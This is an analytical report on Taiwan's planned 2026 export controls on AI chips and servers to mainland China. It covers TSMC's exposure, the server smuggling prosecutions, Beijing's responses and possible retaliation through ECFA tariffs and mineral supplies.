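The 7 per cent share excludes chips that TSMC makes for foreign companies to sell in China, because TSMC sorts its revenue by where the customer has its headquarters. A chip made for Nvidia counts as North American revenue even if it ends up in Shanghai. The share is therefore the most TSMC could lose from its own mainland customers, but the loss of Nvidia's sales to China needs a separate estimate.

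### The lawful trade that a ban would stop

A Taiwanese ban would add to the losses only by blocking sales that American rules allow. If Taiwan copied the American threshold and accepted American licences, the ban would block hardly any of these sales.

| Sale to a mainland buyer | US rules | Lawful trade lost through a Taiwanese ban |
|---|---|---|
| B300 server, no US licence | Forbidden | None |
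| H200 server with a US licence | Allowed | None while Beijing blocks purchases; later, only if Taiwan refuses a permit |
| AI chip too weak to need a US licence | Allowed | None if Taiwan uses the same threshold |
| TSMC's ordinary phone or car chips | Usually allowed | None |

The best estimate of the added loss for 2026 is thus close to zero, provided Taiwan follows the American rules as closely as Bloomberg's sources expected. The most likely exception is the H200. Washington approved sales of that chip to ten Chinese companies, but none had received any by mid-May, according to *Ball game's over* (2026), a commentary from the American think tank Brookings.

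Sales of an earlier chip give a rough upper limit on what TSMC could lose. Brookings estimates that Nvidia earned US$12–15 billion in 2024 from the H20, a weaker processor designed for the Chinese market. If Beijing relented and Chinese companies were set to spend US$15 billion a year on H200s, but Taiwan blocked their export, TSMC would lose less than 9 per cent of its expected 2026 revenue even if the whole sum would have gone to it. Its actual loss would be much smaller, because Nvidia's price also covers memory, design work and a large profit.

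TSMC could probably sell the unused capacity to other customers. In the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, chief executive C.C. Wei told analysts that the gap between demand and supply was "so big". He said packaging, the step that joins chips and memory into a finished processor, was so tight that it was limiting his customers' growth, and he expected strong demand until 2029 or 2030. Executives have an incentive to sound confident on these calls, but the next quarter's results supported him. *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%* (黃, 2026) reported third-quarter revenue of US$46.72 billion, which was above the top of the company's forecast. Revenue rose by US$6.5 billion from the previous quarter, more than twice what mainland customers had paid in the first quarter.

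TSMC's managers had already said in October 2025 that they expected dramatic growth in AI even if access to China stayed limited, according to Webull's *TSMC (TSM) Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript*.

Chen Binhua's milder prediction, that Taiwan would lose its core advantages faster, is harder to test because he set no date. There was little sign of such a loss in 2026. Wealth Professional's *Chipmaker's revenue jumps 67.9% on surging AI demand* cites an estimate by Counterpoint Research that TSMC had 73 per cent of the "pure-foundry" market in the first quarter. That market excludes companies that also make their own chips, such as Samsung and Intel, so the figure somewhat overstates TSMC's lead.

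### Compliance costs and retaliation

The companies that assemble AI servers have more reason to complain than TSMC does, though the ban would probably burden them more with paperwork and legal risk than with lost Chinese orders. If the ministry puts AI servers on its control list, Article 13 of the Foreign Trade Act will require a permit for exports to every destination, including the United States, even though the rule is aimed at China. The ministry could reduce this burden by exempting friendly countries or approving many shipments at once.

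That step would probably cost companies money mainly through delay. At the price Keelung prosecutors gave in May, 50 servers are worth about US$15.6 million. If a company borrows at 5 per cent a year, holding that order for a month costs it about US$65,000, or 0.4 per cent of the price. That is tolerable, though it matters more to assemblers, whose margins are much thinner than TSMC's.

Companies would also have to check their customers more carefully. In the August smuggling case, prosecutors said the accused had claimed that 130 servers were for a site in Taiwan. The Institute for the Study of War reported that the site did not have enough rack space, power or bandwidth to run them. A seller who compared the order with the building could have spotted the problem. TSMC already makes similar checks for commercial reasons. Wei said in July that it looks at its customers' data centre buildings,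 locations and racks to make sure that its chips will not sit in storage. A large server maker could afford such checks, but a small reseller would find them harder. If Taiwan makes diversion a crime, a careless reseller may have to convince prosecutors that it did not know where its servers were going.

Park, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that American export controls impose uneven costs on allied economies and that Washington should offset them if it wants the cooperation to last. His main example is Japan, which agreed in 2023 to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment although some officials and executives feared for firms with many Chinese customers. Taiwan has a weaker case for compensation because it would mostly be adding its own penalties to an existing ban, whereas Japan was giving up surging sales.

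Some people in Taiwan argued the opposite, that stricter rules would attract foreign customers who wanted trustworthy suppliers. TSMC's record results do not support this claim, because they resulted from worldwide demand for AI and came before any new rule took effect.

Retaliation could do Taiwan much more harm than the loss of a few Chinese server orders. The Institute for the Study of War, citing Nikkei Asia's anonymous industry sources, reported in August that mainland customs were limiting or delaying shipments of germanium- and quartz-based materials to Taiwan. The delays lasted months and cost makers of chip equipment some of their revenue. One Taiwanese executive said that the island had no other source of quartz good enough for the chip industry, and the mainland controls about 60 per cent of the world's germanium. The institute, which studies military threats and tends to take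 a severe view of Beijing, did not connect the delays to the AI chip plan, and they did not prevent TSMC's record third quarter. But a long stoppage could badly hurt Taiwan's industry.

### Whether export bans hold back the mainland

The best figure supporting Li Yong and Chen's claim that export bans cannot stop the mainland appeared in November in Xinhua's *Mainland slams Taiwan's DPP authorities for sacrificing island's interests to follow U.S* (2026). The mainland's "smart computing power", its capacity for AI work, reached 2,592 EFLOPS at the end of September, up about 1,540 EFLOPS, or 146 per cent, from a year before. One EFLOPS is a quintillion calculations a second.

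If the total counts calculations on 16-bit numbers, as Chinese official figures usually do, it equals the computing power of roughly 2.6 million H200s, which is a lot for a country under an embargo. But Xinhua published the figure to support a government spokeswoman and did not report who made the chips. The total presumably includes Nvidia processors that Chinese companies bought before the controls tightened, so its growth does not show that domestic factories can replace restricted imports.

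Those factories have made progress. Brookings notes that in 2023 Huawei released a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC, four years after Washington began cutting Huawei off from American technology. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since optimised V4, a model close to the best in the world, for Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei also plans to stack chips in a design it calls LogicFolding, so that SMIC would not need the Dutch lithography machines it cannot buy.

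Huawei says this will let it match the performance of TSMC's 1.4-nanometre chips by 2031. TSMC intends to start volume production of those chips in 2028, so Huawei would be three years behind even if it met its target. In the third quarter of 2026, TSMC earned 69 per cent of its revenue from wafers made with processes newer than its 7-nanometre generation.

Chinese AI models are closer to the frontier than Chinese chips are. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) calculated from benchmark scores that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best American models on public sale. In cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI found that downloadable models were further behind, by six to seven months.

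Brookings blames the lag on a shortage of computing power caused by the export controls. This claim is somewhat more credible because the same commentary opposes further controls and argues that the United States has already lost the Chinese chip market. Google, which designs AI chips and sells computing services abroad, donates to Brookings, though Brookings says its donors do not influence such pieces. The Institute for the Study of War also says that the controls have constrained Chinese AI, but it offers no data.

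The trouble Chinese companies take to get chips is better evidence of a shortage, since they would have little reason to take it if they had enough good chips at home. ByteDance and Alibaba have reportedly rented Nvidia processors in Singapore and Malaysia, and smugglers' customers were willing to buy B300 servers through shell companies without the normal warranty or repairs.

Brookings considers this outside supply marginal, but an estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips went to Chinese subsidiaries abroad suggests otherwise. *Washington moves to block Chinese firms located outside China* (2026), a Global Times article reprinted by the state trade-promotion body CCPIT, attributes the estimate to a single industry source quoted by Reuters. Every 100,000 chips as powerful as the H200 would provide about 100 EFLOPS, or 4 per cent of the mainland's reported total. The same number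 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips would provide more than twice that. If the source was right, Chinese companies had quite a large reserve of computing power abroad, and the American guidance of 31 May was aimed at a real gap.

Export controls could be working moderately well even if Chinese models lag American ones by only a few months. Benchmarks measure the best model a company can build, and a company short of chips may put most of them into one good model and then struggle to serve its customers. Some Chinese models may also be as good as they are partly because their developers rented chips abroad. But the controls may not explain the whole lag, since American companies also have more money to spend.

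The two experts quoted in the Global Times article go further than Li Yong, arguing that the controls speed up China's progress. One of them, Zhou Mi, works for a research institute under the Ministry of Commerce, so he was unlikely to say that the embargo was hurting China. Still, the argument is plausible for chipmaking, because Huawei has a protected home market that it would not have if its rivals could buy Nvidia's best products. The controls can slow Chinese AI for some years while helping the Chinese chip industry, and Washington may regret that tradeoff if the industry catches up.

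Taiwan's ban would add little to either effect. The 74 servers that reached mainland buyers in the August case held about 600 B300s, assuming the usual eight chips each. That is well under 0.1 per cent of the mainland's reported computing power. The American case against Supermicro employees involved servers worth billions of dollars, so the undetected trade may be much larger. But nobody has shown how much of it passes through Taiwan, and smugglers can move to other countries. Li Yong was therefore probably right that this ban would not hold the mainland back much, although his broader claim about all export bans is too strong.

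### Why Beijing objects to losing chips it will not buy

Chinese authorities have kept their own companies from buying the H200, which makes their anger at a Taiwanese ban look odd. Commerce secretary Howard Lutnick told a Senate hearing in April that China's central government "has not let them, as of yet, buy the chips". The Trump administration had faced criticism at home for approving the sales, so it had some interest in stressing that none had happened. Reuters reported at the time that disagreements over sales terms in both countries were delaying shipments. In June, however, Brookings blamed the lack of sales on Beijing's objections.

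Beijing is motivated partly by what happened with Nvidia's H20 chip. Washington allowed Nvidia to sell the H20 to China, blocked sales in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. Nvidia took a US$5.5 billion loss because of the block, and Chinese authorities later told companies not to buy the chip, citing security. Brookings argues that these authorities expect Washington to block the H200 too, as soon as Chinese developers come to depend on it.

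They also want to give Chinese chipmakers time to grow. Brookings compares this to how Beijing kept Visa and Mastercard out of domestic payments for years while the local network, UnionPay, improved. China lost a WTO case over the exclusion in 2012, but Mastercard did not process a domestic transaction there until 2024, and Visa was still waiting for a licence in June 2026. In the meantime, shops and customers put up with worse service, as Chinese AI companies now do with weaker chips.

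Brookings adds that Beijing cares less than Washington about having the best model. Its policy is to spread useful AI through the economy. China has advantages in doing this because it generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States and, by some estimates, its models cost a sixth as much to use. With these priorities, Beijing can accept a shortage of the best chips for a few years.

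Beijing can refuse American chips and still object to a foreign ban because it wants to make the choice itself. It can lift its own restriction at any time, make exceptions for favoured companies, or offer to buy H200s as part of a deal with Washington. It could do none of this under a ban controlled by Taipei. The two restrictions also cover different products. Beijing turned down the H200, while Taiwan's plan would mainly affect the more powerful B300, which some Chinese companies clearly want but Washington does not let them buy.

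Beijing would have a political reason to object even if the ban didn't reduce China's access to chips, because a Taiwanese court that jails people for selling to Shanghai is treating the mainland as a foreign threat. Chen's complaint about "abusing the judiciary" fits this political objection better than an economic one.

Beijing's refusal to buy weakens its economic argument. It warns Taiwanese companies that they will lose the mainland market if Taiwan imposes a ban, but it has itself closed part of that market to them. Taiwanese factories would have made the H200s and many of the servers that Beijing told Chinese companies not to order.

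### Whether Taiwan is losing its chip industry

In June, mainland commentators said the export ban would "hollow out" Taiwan's chip industry, a charge previously made about TSMC's American factories. A ban could do that only if the lost Chinese sales left plants in Taiwan idle or led TSMC not to build new ones. Neither is likely, because demand far exceeds supply.

A better version of the argument is that losing Chinese customers makes Taiwan depend more on American ones, who can then demand factories in America. TSMC does depend heavily on North American customers, who provided more than 75 per cent of its revenue in autumn 2026 (서, 2026, *TSMC, 3분기 매출 62조원대 신기록...AI 반도체 호황 이어져*). But their share was already 75 per cent in the last quarter of 2024 and 74 per cent a year later, so the latest controls cannot have created the dependence.

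Beijing has a stronger case about investment. In July TSMC added US$100 billion to its plans for Arizona, bringing the total to US$265 billion. The total exceeds four years of the company's entire capital spending at the 2026 rate of US$60–64 billion, though Wei gave no schedule. In October he said TSMC was also considering Texas and had brought forward production at its second Arizona plant to the third quarter of 2027, 张 reported. Wei attributed the expansion to demand from American customers. A UBS analyst suggested another motive on the July call, telling Wei that the extra money was important for securing TSMC's business in the United States.

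TSMC plans to build 13 plants for advanced chips and packaging in Taiwan over the next several years, and five or six overseas, according to 张, so about 70 per cent of its new plants will be on the island. The Taiwanese plants include another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, which should start volume production in the first half of 2028. Wallstreetcn, a mainland outlet with no reason to favour Taipei, reported these figures without disputing them.

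Plants differ in size, so their number is only a rough guide to capacity. Lien Hsien-ming forecast before the July announcement that less than 15 per cent of TSMC's advanced processes would be in the United States in 2029. He might now give a higher figure, although plants announced in mid-2026 will probably produce little by then.

Taiwan's share of the industry can fall even as its output grows. If TSMC made 95 units of advanced chips in Taiwan and 5 abroad, and these rose to 130 and 23, Taiwan's share would drop from 95 to 85 per cent, but its output would rise by 37 per cent. These figures are invented, but TSMC's building plans suggest a similar pattern. "Hollowing out" would be a fair description only if production in Taiwan shrank, or if the most advanced work moved away and did not return.

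Taiwan's government has responded mainly by pointing to construction at home. Wealth Professional reported that in July Wu Cheng-wen, the minister in charge of the National Science and Technology Council, said one new TSMC packaging plant in the southern county of Chiayi was already in mass production and a second would start soon. The government also had reason to publicize such plants because it needed the legislature to approve its trade agreement with Washington.

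TSMC's American factories cost it money, as Peng Qing'en of the TAO argued in January. The company expects its overseas plants to lower its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, by two to three percentage points at first and by three to four later. Two to three points of third-quarter revenue is US$0.9 billion to US$1.4 billion. TSMC can afford this, since its gross margin was 66.4 per cent, nearly seven points higher than a year earlier. But the overseas plants cost it far more each quarter than the proposed AI chip export ban would.

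## July to December 2026: Taiwan's plan advances and Beijing responds again

By early December 2026, six months after Bloomberg's report, Taiwan had not yet put its AI chip controls into force. The economy minister had confirmed that the controls would cover AI servers and carry prison terms, and prosecutors had charged nine people under existing law. The Taiwan Affairs Office (TAO) criticised the plan again in November, once more without threatening a penalty.

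### The June searches and Kung's answer to the legislature

On 29 June investigators searched the Taiwanese offices of Supermicro, its distributor Albatron and the data centre operator Chief Telecom. They were investigating six people at the time, according to the Institute for the Study of War. One of the three people charged in the March case in the United States managed Supermicro's Taiwan office.

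The Fujian news site 台海网, citing the Hong Kong agency China Review News, reported that the Taiwanese investigators had used intelligence from the American Institute in Taiwan, the de facto US embassy, and had searched 12 sites. Focus Taiwan had given the same number for the first searches in May, so one of the outlets may have mixed up the two operations.

American help with the searches gave some support to Beijing's claim that Taiwan was enforcing Washington's rules. But the suspected offences included lying to Taiwanese officials, which Taiwan would have reason to investigate no matter who supplied the tip.

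Two days later Chung Chia-pin, a DPP legislator, told Kung Ming-hsin that Taiwan needed a more complete system to keep advanced chips and related equipment from reaching the mainland. Kung agreed and said his ministry was reviewing its controls. China Review News said the exchange looked arranged, with a friendly legislator helping a minister signal a new policy. That is plausible, but the signal was not very new, since Kung had said on 17 June that his ministry was amending the relevant laws.

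The agency expected the new rules soon. It also incorrectly wrote that Taiwan's Foreign Trade Act did not control exports of chipmaking equipment to the mainland. This was an error because selling some of those machines without a license could already lead to five years in prison.

### ECFA as a possible means of retaliation

China Review News went further than the TAO had in June by naming a way for Beijing to retaliate. It warned that any mainland countermeasures could hurt the many traditional manufacturers, smaller firms, farmers and fishing businesses in Taiwan that depended on lower tariffs under the Economic Cooperation Framework Agreement (ECFA). The agency usually supports Beijing's position on Taiwan but does not speak for any ministry, so this was a commentator's suggestion and not an official threat.

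Taiwan and the mainland signed ECFA in June 2010, when the Kuomintang governed Taiwan. They meant it as a framework for later agreements on goods, services and investment, but never completed most of them. Its main practical result is the "early harvest" list, under which the mainland agreed to remove tariffs on 539 Taiwanese products and Taiwan agreed to do the same for 267 mainland products. The Taiwanese products include petrochemicals, textiles, machinery, vehicle parts and 18 farm and fishery products.

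Beijing had used these concessions against Taiwan before. In December 2023 the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) concluded that Taiwan's bans on about 2,500 mainland products were a trade barrier. China's Tariff Commission then suspended the lower rates on 12 Taiwanese petrochemical products from 1 January 2024, less than two weeks before Taiwan's presidential election. On 31 May, eleven days after Lai took office, it announced the same for another 134 products, including plastics, textiles and machinery, from 15 June. The commission said that Taiwan's bans violated ECFA. Taiwan called the suspensions economic coercion, and their timing suggests that trade was not the only reason.

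The two suspensions covered a little over a quarter of the original list. In September 2024 Beijing also ended a tariff exemption it had granted outside ECFA for 34 kinds of Taiwanese fruit, vegetables and seafood.

When Beijing suspends a tariff concession, importers can still buy the product but must pay the ordinary duty again. If a Taiwanese factory sells US$10 million of plastic a year to mainland customers and the ordinary duty is 6.5 per cent, losing the concession adds US$650,000 a year to the customers' costs. The factory must then cut its price, persuade them to pay more or lose some orders, which could wipe out its profit if its margins are thin.

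To show how much Taiwan had at stake, the agency gave figures for cross-strait trade in 2025.

| Cross-strait trade in 2025, as given by China Review News | US$ billion | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Mainland imports from Taiwan | 230.7 | +6.0% |
| Mainland exports to Taiwan | 83.5 | +11.2% |
| Total | 314.3 | +7.3% |
| Taiwan's surplus | 147.1 | Not given |

The total is consistent with China's official customs data. Customs recorded about US$293 billion of cross-strait trade in 2024, and 7.3 per cent growth brings that to US$314 billion. The agency was wrong to call this a record, because the same data show about US$328 billion in 2021. Taiwan's statistics show lower exports to the mainland, partly because the two sides count goods that pass through Hong Kong differently.

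Taiwan is less exposed to an ECFA suspension than the surplus makes it look. Over 80 per cent of its exports to the mainland are chips and parts for electronic and communications products, according to 商傳媒's *臺灣研擬收緊先進晶片出口管制* (2026), which summarises reports in the Taipei Times. Chips and many other electronics enter the mainland duty-free under a World Trade Organization agreement on information technology, so they would still do so if Beijing cancelled ECFA entirely.

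If the same share applies to the mainland's import figure, other goods make up less than US$46 billion of the trade. A 6.5 per cent duty on all of them would be about US$3 billion a year. Ending ECFA would probably cost less, since the list never covered all of those goods and Beijing has already suspended part of it.

Taiwan's economy could absorb that, but the cost would fall mostly on companies and farmers who have gained little from the AI boom. They might well blame the government for a policy designed around Nvidia's servers. This gives Beijing a reason to use ECFA, but doing so would also hurt many of the people it tries to win over with invitations and special measures.

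### The August charges

On 24 August prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people, including one Nvidia employee and two from Supermicro, over the 130 servers with B300 chips. Customs officers had stopped 56, but the other 74 reached mainland customers. The prosecutors asked for five years in prison for four of the accused, including a senior Nvidia manager whom they called the core figure in the scheme.

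The Institute for the Study of War gave five years as the maximum sentence for "server-export offenses" under Taiwanese law. But Taiwan had no export offence covering these servers, so the figure presumably comes from forgery law, which allows up to five years for forging private documents.

If so, the planned controls would not raise the maximum sentence, because the Foreign Trade Act also sets it at five years. The main change would be that prosecutors no longer had to prove false paperwork, since it could be enough to show that someone had knowingly shipped a listed server to the mainland without a permit.

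The charges can support either side of the argument over whether Taiwan needed the new rule. Prosecutors had brought a large case without it, and customs had stopped 43 per cent of the servers. But the existing system relied heavily on companies to check their customers, and prosecutors accused an employee of the chip designer of helping to get this sale approved. A Taiwanese permit requirement would add a check by officials who did not stand to gain from the sale.

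### October: AI servers and prison terms

Kung explained the plan most clearly in a mid-October interview with Bloomberg. Taiwan would add AI servers and advanced semiconductors to its export-control list, and anyone who smuggled them to China would face criminal charges under the Foreign Trade Act. The penalty would be up to five years in prison, a fine of about US$92,500, or both, according to Tom's Hardware's *Taiwan targets illicit AI server exports to China with five-year prison terms*. 自由時報 reported that Kung did not say when the changes would take effect.

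In June the ministry had confirmed it was talking to Washington about controls on advanced chips, and Kung had said it was amending the relevant laws. He now confirmed the criminal penalties, which Bloomberg had reported, citing anonymous sources. He also said the rule would cover complete servers, which is how the hardware had left Taiwan in the known cases.

Listing the goods would by itself bring only administrative penalties, so Kung's promise of prison terms implies that the ministry also meant to name mainland China as a restricted region for AI chips and servers, or to amend the Act.

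Kung said that some of Taiwan's controls "will correspond to American ones" because Taiwan had made "quite some commitments" in the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART). His answer helped Beijing, because mainland commentators had said since June that Taiwan was acting to satisfy Washington, and the responsible minister now gave an agreement with Washington as a main reason. But he said nothing to support the TAO's further claim that the DPP wanted help towards independence in return.

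### November: copying the reach of the American rule

By early November the ministry was planning to align Taiwan's regulations with the Foreign Direct Product Rule (FDPR) under the ART, according to *Taiwan eyes US FDPR alignment to block AI transshipment* (Chuang, 2026) in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES. The stated aim was to keep restricted countries from getting advanced chips and servers through Taiwan.

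Taiwan could control its own exports without exactly copying the FDPR, which covers goods made abroad with American technology, because chips leaving Taiwan are already under its jurisdiction. "Alignment" could simply mean that Taiwan requires a permit whenever the FDPR requires an American licence. Exporters would then have one set of products to check, and Taiwanese prosecutors could punish sales that previously broke only American law.

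A broader version would still apply to goods after they left Taiwan. Suppose a Taiwanese company sells a B300 server to a data centre in Malaysia, which later sells it to a company in Shanghai. The American rule still applies to the second sale. An ordinary Taiwanese permit system mainly controls the first, although prosecutors might be able to charge the exporter if it knew about the planned resale. If Taiwan claimed authority over the resale too, it would be adopting a practice that Beijing calls "long-arm jurisdiction" when Washington uses it, and it would have far less power than Washington to make foreign companies comply.

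The narrower version seems more likely. The ministry has consistently said it is concerned about servers that reach China from Taiwan through other places, and it can deal with much of that by checking buyers and punishing Taiwanese exporters who lie about them.

### The TAO's answer of 4 November

On the day Chuang's article appeared, a reporter asked Zhu Fenglian at the TAO's briefing about Taiwanese officials' recent statements on tighter controls. In Xinhua's English account, Zhu said the DPP authorities were following American policy for political gain and harming local industries and the public. She said the controls obstructed companies' normal operations and that attempts to blockade the mainland's development would never stop its progress. She called on businesses on both sides of the strait to work together more closely.

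She announced no countermeasure, which is more revealing than Chen Binhua's silence in June. Taiwan had not yet confirmed the details then, so Chen could reasonably give a conditional answer. By November Kung had publicly described the products and the penalties, and Beijing could no longer treat the plan as a rumour. It still had an incentive to wait, however, because Taiwan had not published a rule or a starting date.

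Zhu's answer also reads as milder than Chen's. In Xinhua's account, Zhu does not repeat Chen's complaint about abusing the judiciary, even though Kung had just confirmed the prison terms, or his prediction that Taiwan would lose its core industrial advantages. Part of the difference may come from the translation. Xinhua had softened Chen's language in June, so its English text is a poor guide to how harsh Zhu was in Chinese. Xinhua is less likely to have left out a threat, because a threat is more newsworthy than an insult.

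### Beijing threatens Washington instead

Two weeks later Beijing threatened countermeasures over chips. On 16 November the US Commerce Department issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced computing, aimed at Chinese companies that rent processing power in other countries. The rule required licences to ship advanced chips to companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil, according to the Xinhua report *US chip export restrictions 'typical economic coercion': Chinese foreign ministry* (2026).

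Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the rule typical economic coercion the next day and promised "necessary measures". MOFCOM was more direct in its reply, which the mainland site ifeng carried as *美国限制远程获取先进半导体，商务部回应* (2026). It accused Washington of going against an important consensus between the two countries' leaders and said China would take countermeasures (反制措施) if the United States persisted.

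The TAO may have been so restrained because Beijing saves its threats for rules that exist. When Beijing threatened Washington in November, the American rule was official and about to take effect, while Taiwan's was still a plan. This explanation is simpler and fits the evidence better than another that was possible in June, that Beijing did not want to disturb its improving relations with Washington, since by November it was openly prepared to strain them.

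The two rules' difference in economic importance may also have mattered. The American rule threatened the data centres in Southeast Asia where Chinese companies rent computing power, while Taiwan's would mostly repeat an American ban on direct sales.

The American rule soon affected Taiwanese companies. 商傳媒 reported that Gigabyte had held back some server orders for Southeast Asia while it waited for licences, though Gigabyte said customers' demand had not fallen. The region accounts for 20 to 25 per cent of its server business. Three larger server makers, Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron, were assessing the effect on their deliveries. Within weeks, the American rule had disrupted more of Gigabyte's lawful trade than Taiwan's own plan was likely to.

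The rule also affected Taiwanese chip factories. The United States had previously let approved factories and packaging plants export certain chips without a licence. 創新聞's *黃仁勳遭美國國會盯上！* (2026) cited the economics ministry as saying that this exemption would no longer apply if the company that designed the chip was in China or certain other countries, including Malaysia and Singapore. A Taiwanese factory would then need a licence in advance, even if the United States had approved the factory.

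### TSMC's reported Texas plant

Zhu was much harsher on 2 December, when asked about a report that TSMC might spend US$22.6 billion on a chip plant in Texas. She accused the DPP of "kneeling to the United States and selling out Taiwan", according to state broadcaster CCTV's text of her answer, *国台办：民进党当局持续“跪美卖台”* (2026). She said outside forces were draining the blood from the island's best industries, and that moving advanced chip production abroad was an inevitable step in hollowing out its semiconductor industry.

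She also called the DPP authorities a willing chess piece in an American effort to use Taiwan against China, and a "cash machine" for bringing manufacturing back to the United States. The TAO had used the same metaphors in January when discussing TSMC's Arizona plants.

| | 17 June, Chen Binhua | 4 November, Zhu Fenglian | 2 December, Zhu Fenglian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Reported AI chip controls | Officials' statements on wider controls | TSMC's reported Texas plant |
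| DPP's alleged motive | American support for independence | Political gain | Political self-interest |
| Harm to Taiwan | Faster loss of core advantages | Disruption to businesses | Hollowing out of the chip industry |
| Kneeling or selling out | No | No | Yes |
| Appeal to Taiwanese businesses | Yes | Yes | No |
| Threat of countermeasures | No | No | No |

The November column is based on Xinhua's paraphrase, which may leave out some of the harsher language. Even so, between January and December the TAO used its most colourful phrases about factories, in response to the memorandum, TSMC's July investment in its American subsidiary and the Texas report. Its two answers on export controls dealt more with markets, technology and cooperation.

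One likely reason is that many people in Taiwan worry about TSMC moving abroad, whatever they think of Beijing. Zhu began her December answer by saying that the fears of "insightful people" on the island were coming true. Few Taiwanese voters have as much at stake in whether a reseller can ship Nvidia servers to Shanghai, and a long public argument about it would draw attention to the smuggling. The TAO may also find it easier to invite companies to trade with the mainland when it is discussing trade rather than factories.

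The Texas project is too small to justify the word "inevitable". The reported US$22.6 billion is less than a tenth of the US$265 billion that TSMC already planned to spend in Arizona, and TSMC was building most of its new plants in Taiwan.

### December: Nvidia's filing and the ministry's statement

On 4 December Nvidia told American regulators that it was re-examining whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules. The company also delayed its quarterly report, and its board was investigating whether anyone had broken export rules, according to Stan (2026) in *Taiwan says it is working with the US to stop AI servers*. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just acknowledged to the US Congress that smugglers were moving the company's powerful chips abroad, AFP reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *Taiwan reviews chip export controls after Nvidia scandal*.

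The Financial Times reported that Nvidia had asked Taiwanese server makers to pause shipments. Asus and Compal responded in stock exchange filings that their operations were normal and they followed export rules. Taiwan's main share index fell 5.1 per cent on 7 December, the first trading day after Nvidia's filing. Investors had several reasons to sell, including the delayed accounts, so the fall does not measure their view of export controls.

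Taiwan's Ministry of Economic Affairs responded on Sunday, 6 December. It said it was "reviewing supporting measures to expand export controls on advanced chips" (Hürriyet Daily News' translation), based on the ART and existing trade law. It was consulting companies about the plan and working with American authorities on suspected shipments through third countries, several of which had already led to judicial investigations. It gave no details of the wider controls and did not answer AFP's questions about them.

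創新聞 quoted the ministry as saying it wanted to consider companies' practical needs as well as international rules. The ministry had held 18 sessions that year to remind exporters of Taiwanese and foreign controls and urge them to check their buyers. These sessions may help careful companies avoid mistakes but are unlikely to stop someone who means to deceive customs.

The statement confirms that the planned controls were not in force in early December. It also sounds slightly more tentative than Kung did in October, when he spoke of a plan to list the products. The ministry may have been cautious because it was still consulting companies, or because the new American rule had changed what it needed to match. The reference to existing trade law suggests that the ministry hoped to act by public notice, without a vote in the legislature. Until it does, an honest but unlicensed sale of a B300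 server to an unlisted mainland buyer breaks American rules but no Taiwanese export law.

### Whether Beijing had retaliated

Beijing announced no countermeasure to the plan in either of the TAO's answers about it, and the December reports on the ministry's statement mention none. An unannounced countermeasure is harder to rule out. The best candidate is the slow clearance of germanium, quartz and permanent magnets at mainland customs, which Nikkei Asia reported on 20 August. The Institute for the Study of War said mainland authorities had questioned suppliers about their customers and shipments. Quartz shortages in particular hurt makers of chip equipment, an industry Beijing might target if it wanted to answer a chip ban in kind.

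But germanium goes into thermal cameras, and the magnets into aircraft and advanced robots, so the delays fit a campaign against Taiwan's defence industry at least as well as retaliation for the chip plan. MOFCOM had listed mostly defence companies in July 2025, and Beijing had restricted germanium exports to the United States since 2023, long before Taiwan considered the AI chip controls. Unexplained delays are also a poor deterrent, because Taiwan's government cannot tell which policy it would have to drop to end them. The delays are therefore weak evidence of retaliation for the chip plan, though Beijing could use the same method later.

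China can also use rules against foreign sanctions that it introduced in April 2026. The rules apply outside its borders and allow it to retaliate against countries that block its access to important products. Wu Chia-hsun of the Chung-Hua Institution for Economic Research, a Taiwanese think tank, warned that Taiwanese engineers based in cities such as Shanghai could face enforcement or be unable to leave if the two sides' laws conflicted, 商傳媒 reported. For example, if such an engineer's employer cancelled a server order because Taiwan had refused a permit, the company would be obeying Taiwanese law, but mainland officials might accuse it of helping to enforce an illegitimate blockade.

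Beijing might find it awkward to call a Taiwanese rule a foreign sanction, since it insists Taiwan is not foreign. It could avoid the problem by saying the company was carrying out American policy, which is how the TAO already describes Taiwan's controls.

The trade truce between China and the United States was due to expire on 10 January 2027, and an arrangement on critical minerals on 27 January. If the two governments did not extend them, Beijing would have less reason to refrain from restricting mineral exports, and Taiwan's chip industry could suffer from a dispute mainly between China and the United States.
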